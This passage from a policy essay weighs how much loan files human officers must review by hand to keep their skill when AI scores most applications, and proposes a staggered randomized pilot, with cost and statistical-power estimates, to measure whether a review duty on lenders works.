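Someone must also have the power to change the schedule. Weitzman notes that an agency can adjust its instrument more flexibly than a legislature but may give in more easily to special interests. A statute could therefore set the formula and the audit method, and leave the agency only to enter the measured numbers.

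Moving to the last row of the schedule would cut Alder's need from about 14 officers to three, and those three would see few real errors. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer calculates the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill:

*h*<sub>min</sub> = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*),

where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how quickly people learn from failures and *γ* is how quickly skill fades. The share rises as the AI improves. It is 75% for software development, where Bauer assumes a 30% failure rate, and 92% for radiology, where he assumes 10%. With similar values, Alder's officers would have to work through about 96% of files even at a 4% error rate.

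That figure is too high to guide policy, because the model assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. Loan officers can also learn from seeded errors and from applications they decide before seeing a score. But the concern has some support. In a study that Bauer cites, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI in other colonoscopies. Other researchers dispute whether the AI caused the drop. A bank that cuts review should keep several officers in practice so that it can expand review again if the software gets worse.

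### Starting in stages to measure the effect

If every lender comes under a new duty on the same day, nobody can tell later whether the duty, better software or the economy changed their decisions. Colorado's law will apply to all deployers at once. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the state brought and how often it gave firms time to fix a violation, but those counts won't show whether reviewers catch more errors.

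A regulator with 40 lenders could instead assign them at random to four groups of ten and bring one group under the duty every six months. Testers would give all 40 lenders seeded cases before the first group starts and again six months after each group starts. Six months after the second group starts, for example, the regulator could compare 20 lenders under the duty with 20 still waiting. The assignment needs to be random because lenders that volunteer to go first are likely to be careful already.

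If each round used 50 wrong refusals and 50 correct ones per lender, at $80 a file, five rounds would cost $1.6 million. Suppose lenders' catch rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points. Comparing two groups of 20 lenders would then usually detect an effect of 15 points or more. This would be enough to detect a change from token to effective review, which raises the catch rate by 48 points at Alder, but not a small improvement.

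Lenders that share a reviewing company should come under the duty at the same time, because otherwise the company may also change how it reviews for lenders not yet covered. Some banks will prepare early, which would make the duty's effect look smaller than it is. The regulator should also count small loans and abandoned applications, since a bank could raise its catch rate by discouraging people with complicated files.

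The same pilot could test whether a price or a minimum works better. In each group, five lenders would have to reach a minimum catch rate, and the other five would pay a charge for each point they missed. By the end, each rule would apply to 20 lenders.

An insurance regulator could get an answer faster by sending randomly selected individual denials to outside doctors. For dismissals, a regulator could stagger the start across employers and have independent arbitrators examine a sample of cases from employers that have started and from those still waiting. That pilot would need many more firms and probably several years, because each employer dismisses few people.
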